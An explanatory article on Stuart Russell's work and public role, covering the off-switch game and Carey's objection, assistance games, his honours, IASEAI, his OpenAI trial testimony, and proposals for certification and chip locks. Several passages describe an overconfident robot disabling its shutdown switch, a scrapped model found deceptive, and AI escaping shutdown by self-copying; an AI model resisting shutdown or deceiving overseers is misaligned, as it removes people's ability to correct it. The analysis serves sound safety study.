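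### What if the machine is wrong, or sure?

The same arithmetic shows how the result can fail. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and e the probability that the person makes a mistake. Acting is then worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the robot's probability that the action is bad. At p = 0.6, the person must be wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, but at p = 0.99 the limit is 1 per cent.

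Ryan Carey objected that the robot's probabilities may themselves be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives cases in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, an error might leave the robot 99.9 per cent sure that a harmful action is good. If it expects the person to be wrong 1 per cent of the time, it values acting at 9.98 and deferring at 9.89, so it disables the switch just when people need it. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on something simpler than the whole reward model being right, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

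Russell's answer in *Human Compatible* is that a machine should give every logically possible human preference some probability, however small, so that it never rules out the true one. The example shows that this is enough only if people never make mistakes, because the robot there still allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared before Carey's paper, warned designers that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, but it left errors in the model to future work, so Carey's objection still stands.

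Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more readily but proposes worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

Others objected that the machine stops deferring once it has learned enough about what people want, because p approaches 1 or 0 and the advantage of deferring disappears. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Smitha Milli, then a doctoral student at CHAI, and her colleagues considered this dependence on uncertainty a feature, while Carey considered it a bug.

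Russell and his co-authors replied that a robot might know exactly what a person values but lack a crucial fact that she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. It would therefore still have a reason to let her stop it. But this reason weakens if the robot comes to know more about the world than she does, which is the situation that worries Russell. They also acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch first, learn what it needed to know and then decide.

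Later work supports both sides. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the person is not fully rational, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single reward function can guarantee five standard conditions for accepting correction at once. This holds across a broad class of problems, including some in which a machine can tamper with its own reward. The paper proposes keeping safety objectives separate and giving them strict priority over the task. This is closer to Carey's position than to Russell's, because obedience would no longer depend on the machine's estimate of what people want.

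### *Human Compatible*

Russell presented the whole argument to general readers in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. The book proposes three principles for people who design AI. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should begin uncertain about those preferences. Human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" covers every choice a person makes.

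The second principle is the one that departs from the standard model. In a podcast interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell called it more a statement of fact than a principle, since a machine will never know people's preferences completely. His goal is what he calls provably beneficial AI, meaning machines that can be proved, from stated assumptions, to benefit people. The off-switch theorem is a small example, which assumes that the person chooses correctly and that the robot is trying to serve her.

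The first principle is hard to apply to more than one person. The original assistance game has one human player, but Russell wrote that the objectives that matter belong to all eight billion of us. A machine that serves two people who want different things must decide how much weight to give each person's preferences, and it cannot work this out from their behaviour alone.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a different criticism in the New York Times, arguing that a machine with general intelligence would also have the common sense and social judgment to moderate its goals. Russell's case depends on the opposite view, that a machine could be extremely good at achieving an objective without having any reason to question it. The vacuum cleaner is an example of this, but it is a simple machine, and Mitchell was writing about generally intelligent ones.

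### Can assistance games work at scale?

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve except in very small examples, because the robot has to plan over every possible set of preferences as well as every possible action. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor. The person already knows her own preferences, so their planner does not treat her as another player who has to learn them. Their method also dropped the assumption that she is perfectly rational.

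Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley tried a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They used Minecraft, a video game in which players build structures out of blocks. The assistant helps a person build a structure without being told which one she wants. It has to work out the design from what she has built so far, and avoid putting blocks in the wrong places. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, whereas most earlier studies had considered only a few goals. AssistanceZero plans ahead like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, using a neural network that predicts what the person will do and what she wants.

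Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on structures it had not seen in training. They paired it with a simulated builder trained to imitate human players. The two completed 79.8 per cent of the structure on average. The assistant contributed 27 per cent of the structure, and the builder took 158 actions. The assistant was more helpful than one trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

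The result shows that a program can help someone whose goal it does not know, even when there are far too many possible goals to check one by one. It does not test the safety argument, because a misplaced block is easy to remove and the assistant had no off switch to disable.

### The centre's former students

CHAI has probably had more influence through the people it trained than through any single theorem. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023, founded the AI safety organisation FAR AI. Dan Hendrycks, a student from 2018 to 2022, directs the Center for AI Safety. Among others CHAI trained, Rohin Shah works on safety at Google DeepMind, Lawrence Chan went to the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT.

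Open Philanthropy had hoped the centre would bring more researchers into the field. These careers are consistent with that, but they don't show how many of the researchers would have worked on safety anyway. Shah, for instance, moved to CHAI in the fourth year of his doctorate because he was already convinced that the problem mattered.

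## What posts, honours and public role does he have today?

Russell has taught at Berkeley for forty years. He is Distinguished Professor of Computer Science there and still has the Smith-Zadeh Chair. He has a second professorship at the University of California, San Francisco, in computational precision health, which uses data and computing to fit medical care to individual patients. The Royal Society lists his San Francisco title as Professor, while the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) lists it as Distinguished Professor. He is an honorary fellow of Wadham, his old Oxford college.

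At Berkeley he co-directs the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which studies the ethical effects of scientific discoveries and tries to involve the public in decisions about them. He became its first director when it opened in January 2022, as CHAI had announced in *Stuart Russell Has Been Selected As Inaugural Director of Kavli Center* (2021). CHAI still lists him as the director, but the Kavli Foundation's *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern Joins Computer Scientist Stuart Russell as Co-Director* reports that Halpern, one of the centre's founders, now leads it with him.

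### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Russell is also founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a Paris-based non-profit that began in 2024. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a webinar the association held that January, gives his title as president pro tempore (temporary president). Mark Nitzberg, who manages CHAI, is the interim executive director. Volunteers run the association, which refuses corporate gifts.

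It held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before an international AI summit there. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave a keynote, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. Russell opened the meeting by comparing humanity to passengers about to board an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever and has no safety standards, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*.

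The second conference took place at UNESCO House in Paris. Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*, gives the dates as 24 to 26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended.

The association also drafts policy. Its council narrowed about 50 proposals for 2026 to a shorter list, which includes a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, privacy for conversations with AI, and rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent. The association can't impose any of these, but it is seeking accreditation at the UN and UNESCO and a formal link with the International Organization for Standardization, which would let it argue for them.

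### Honours

Most of Russell's main honours are for research in general or for technical work, and only one is plainly for AI safety. In the table, IJCAI stands for the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence and ACM for the Association for Computing Machinery.

| Year | Honour | What it rewards | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IJCAI Computers and Thought Award, jointly with Sarit Kraus | Outstanding work by young AI researchers | Technical |
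| 2012–2014 | Blaise Pascal Chair, Paris | Internationally acclaimed foreign scientists in any discipline | Research in general |
| 2021 | Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) | Services to AI research | Research in general |
| 2022 | IJCAI Award for Research Excellence | Bayesian logic, bounded rationality, and learning and inference under uncertainty | Technical |
| 2022 | ACM-AAAI Allen Newell Award, with Bernhard Schölkopf | Work that links AI and computer science to other disciplines | Research across disciplines |
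| 2025 | AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence for the Benefit of Humanity ($25,000) | The theory of provably beneficial AI, and leadership in creating the field of AI safety | Safety |
| 2025 | Fellow of the Royal Society | Scientific achievement | Mainly technical |
| 2025 | Member of the US National Academy of Engineering | Engineering achievement | Mainly technical |

Russell was the second person, after Hector Levesque, to win both of IJCAI's main research awards. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2022 award winners* (2022) includes the citation for the second award, which covers only technical work, although *Human Compatible* had come out three years earlier. The table's description of the Newell Award comes from *2022 ACM-AAAI Allen Newell Award* (Rossi, 2023). Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, presented the award and said that making AI good for society now mattered as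 much as making it more capable.

The 2025 AAAI citation calls machines that solve assistance games provably beneficial to people. This goes further than the evidence, because the proofs depend on assumptions that the citation doesn't mention. Ryan Carey has challenged those assumptions, arguing that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences may stop deferring to people.

Russell has also won outstanding educator awards from ACM and AAAI. He is a fellow of both associations and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

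### Autonomous weapons

Russell wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human approving each attack. His main argument is that a handful of people could launch a million armed drones, whereas a million rifles need a million soldiers to fire them. A small group could therefore kill as many people as a nuclear weapon would, far more cheaply, and could choose its victims.

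In 2017 Russell worked with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, on *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of small drones assassinate political opponents. He presented it at a United Nations meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss such weapons.

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, found the film's plot implausible because it required governments to mass-produce the drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and never develop a defence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a more general case against a ban. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge, and he argued that a machine without those emotions might eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do.

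Arkin's argument is a good reason to study such machines, but it assumes that the person who launches them wants to obey the law, and Russell's argument is about people who don't. Scharre's argument is harder to answer because it depends on how well defences keep up with cheap drones.

IASEAI has considered, and may adopt, a binding rule against its members working on such weapons. This narrower measure needs no treaty and is modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions.

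### Lectures and open letters

In 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, a prominent annual series on BBC Radio 4. His four lectures, titled "Living with Artificial Intelligence", covered superintelligent AI as the biggest event in human history, AI in warfare, AI in the economy, and how people might keep control of AI.

In the 2026 webinar, Russell said he thought AI could displace workers within a decade on a scale similar to the decline in American farm work. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and under 2 per cent in 2000, and even spread over a century, that change caused great upheaval. He also doubted some claims that AI already outperforms people, citing Klarna, a payments company that replaced customer service staff with AI and reversed the decision six months later.

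In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Andrew Ng, Russell's co-author on the first published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, called the proposal a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that having them stop a technology they did not understand would set a bad precedent and delay useful applications in medicine and education.

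Russell also signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 130,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The 2023 letter asked for a pause with a fixed minimum length, whereas this ban would last until both conditions were met. Opponents can reasonably object that nobody has defined either condition precisely. A government could keep the ban forever by disputing the consensus, or end it early by declaring that one existed.

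### Testimony against OpenAI

Russell raised his concerns about competition between AI companies in court in May 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company and two of its other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaking promises to keep OpenAI a non-profit. Altman replied that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

Musk's lawyers called Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He testified in Oakland, California, on 4 May and was Musk's only expert on AI technology. The fee probably doesn't explain his views, because he had signed the pause letter three years earlier.

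Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and warned them not to go beyond Musk's claim that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. Russell nevertheless listed many dangers, including discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks, would have a large and growing lead. He saw a tension between safety and the pursuit of AGI.

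A simple game shows how that tension can arise. Suppose two companies can each be careful or race. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. With a penalty of 2 for racing, each would do better by being careful whatever the other did. Racing would get a company 2 instead of 3 if the other were careful, and −1 instead of 0 if the other raced.

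eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) cited a report from the research organisation RAND that had modelled the race in much the same way. But it criticised Russell's testimony for missing the central legal question. He explained why AI companies in general have an incentive to take risks, and had not come to examine OpenAI's corporate documents or its internal safety policies. His evidence therefore could not show that OpenAI had broken a particular promise. The argument also applied to Musk, as the judge pointed out when she called it ironic that he was building a company in the same field.

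Altman testified the following week. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he rejected the accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed.

### Is perfect alignment the wrong goal?

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a machine's goals match what people want. Russell says he first used the term in 2014, and he now regrets it. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarises, in Ukrainian, an interview he gave to The Information in autumn 2026. He said the word leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, a goal he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that engineers could align a machine once and then leave it to run by itself.

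OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Soon afterwards, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that Russell thought such a decision was overdue.

Russell used the example of a laboratory robot to explain the problem. If the robot can only move around the building, a person can safely tell it to go to the lift, greet a visitor and bring him back, because most of the consequences are easy to foresee. Giving orders this way becomes dangerous when a machine can do much more in the outside world. Russell's alternative is still the assistance game, in which the machine always remains partly uncertain about people's preferences.

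Many alignment researchers would answer that they do not expect perfection either. They want systems reliable enough to use and that people can correct, and they test for specific failures such as deception. Russell's criticism is stronger against developers who treat good test results as proof that a machine's goals are right than against those who expect faults and keep the means to stop the machine.

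### Certifying models like aircraft

In the same interview Russell criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He wanted governments to require certification before a model goes on the market, as they do for passenger aircraft.

He had described such a system in the January webinar. A developer would have to show in advance that its model would not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself, giving advice on biological weapons or impersonating people. The permitted risk would depend on the harm. An occasional impersonation might be tolerable, but he suggested a limit of about one chance in 100 million a year for human extinction.

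Ordinary testing could not establish a figure that low. To be 95 per cent confident that a yearly risk is below p, a tester needs about 3/p years of operation without a failure. For a risk of one in 100 million, that means 300 million years, or 300 years with a million independent copies running at once. A developer would instead need a mathematical argument about how the system works, and nobody can yet give one for a large language model.

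According to Russell, AI companies argue that governments should not set a risk limit because nobody knows how to comply with one. He replied that regulators would never accept this argument from the builder of a nuclear power station. He compared the companies to an airline industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and cannot explain why the birds sometimes eat the passengers. He thinks developers may have to build AI differently if they cannot give guarantees about models trained the current way.

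That makes certification much more drastic than the comparison with aircraft suggests. At the level Russell proposes for extinction risk, it would probably keep every current frontier model off the market. Ng has argued that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. The maker of an electric motor cannot guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb, and a general-purpose model has even more possible uses. Certification before sale also wouldn't address a dangerous model that a company was still testing or using internally, though a slowdown in development might.

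Russell's favourite aviation example helps his argument less than he suggests. He said that Boeing bypassed certification to rush out the 737 Max 8, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft before either crash, but it had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. The case supports certification by an independent regulator with enough expertise to question the manufacturer, which AI regulators would find hard to acquire.

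Russell also wants AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause. They would then need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures, as they did when domestic electricity was new and often caused fires. Liability doesn't require a regulator to understand the technology first, but it works poorly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

### Open-weight models and locked chips

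A certificate would have little effect on a model that people can download and alter. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numbers that make the models work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In November 2026 Russell told ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, that within a year such models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he reasoned that users can remove the safeguards and ask for help in making biological weapons, and that nobody can recall the software once it has spread.

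Supporters of open weights argue that releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it, lets hospitals and companies keep private data on their own computers, and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them, because it saw too little evidence that they added to existing risks. That advice concerned much weaker models than those of 2026, but its test is still sensible, because the danger depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker could learn or do without it.

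Russell's remedy is a security lock that manufacturers would build into chips. Before running a program, the chip would check a proof that the program met certain safety rules, and it would refuse to run any program without one. Evading the rule would be difficult because making advanced chips takes hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment and tens of thousands of engineers, whereas copying software costs almost nothing. Each chip would check proofs itself, which Russell says would avoid the need for a central authority.

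Someone would still have to write the rules, and they would have great power over what other people's computers could run. Chips already in use have no such lock. The scheme also needs the same kind of proof as certification does, so it could not yet distinguish a safe language model from a dangerous one.

Russell told ERR that AI agents also need a universal shutdown mechanism, with a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. He admitted this would be hard to build. A few weeks earlier, Dan Bogdanov, who directs the information security institute at the Estonian company Cybernetica, had dismissed the danger of AI acting on its own. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), he called talk of machines that go mad and break into servers a smokescreen for more ordinary cyber and economic risks. If he is right, a shutdown code should be a low priority.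 Russell's warning about open weights would still need an answer, because it concerns people who deliberately misuse AI.
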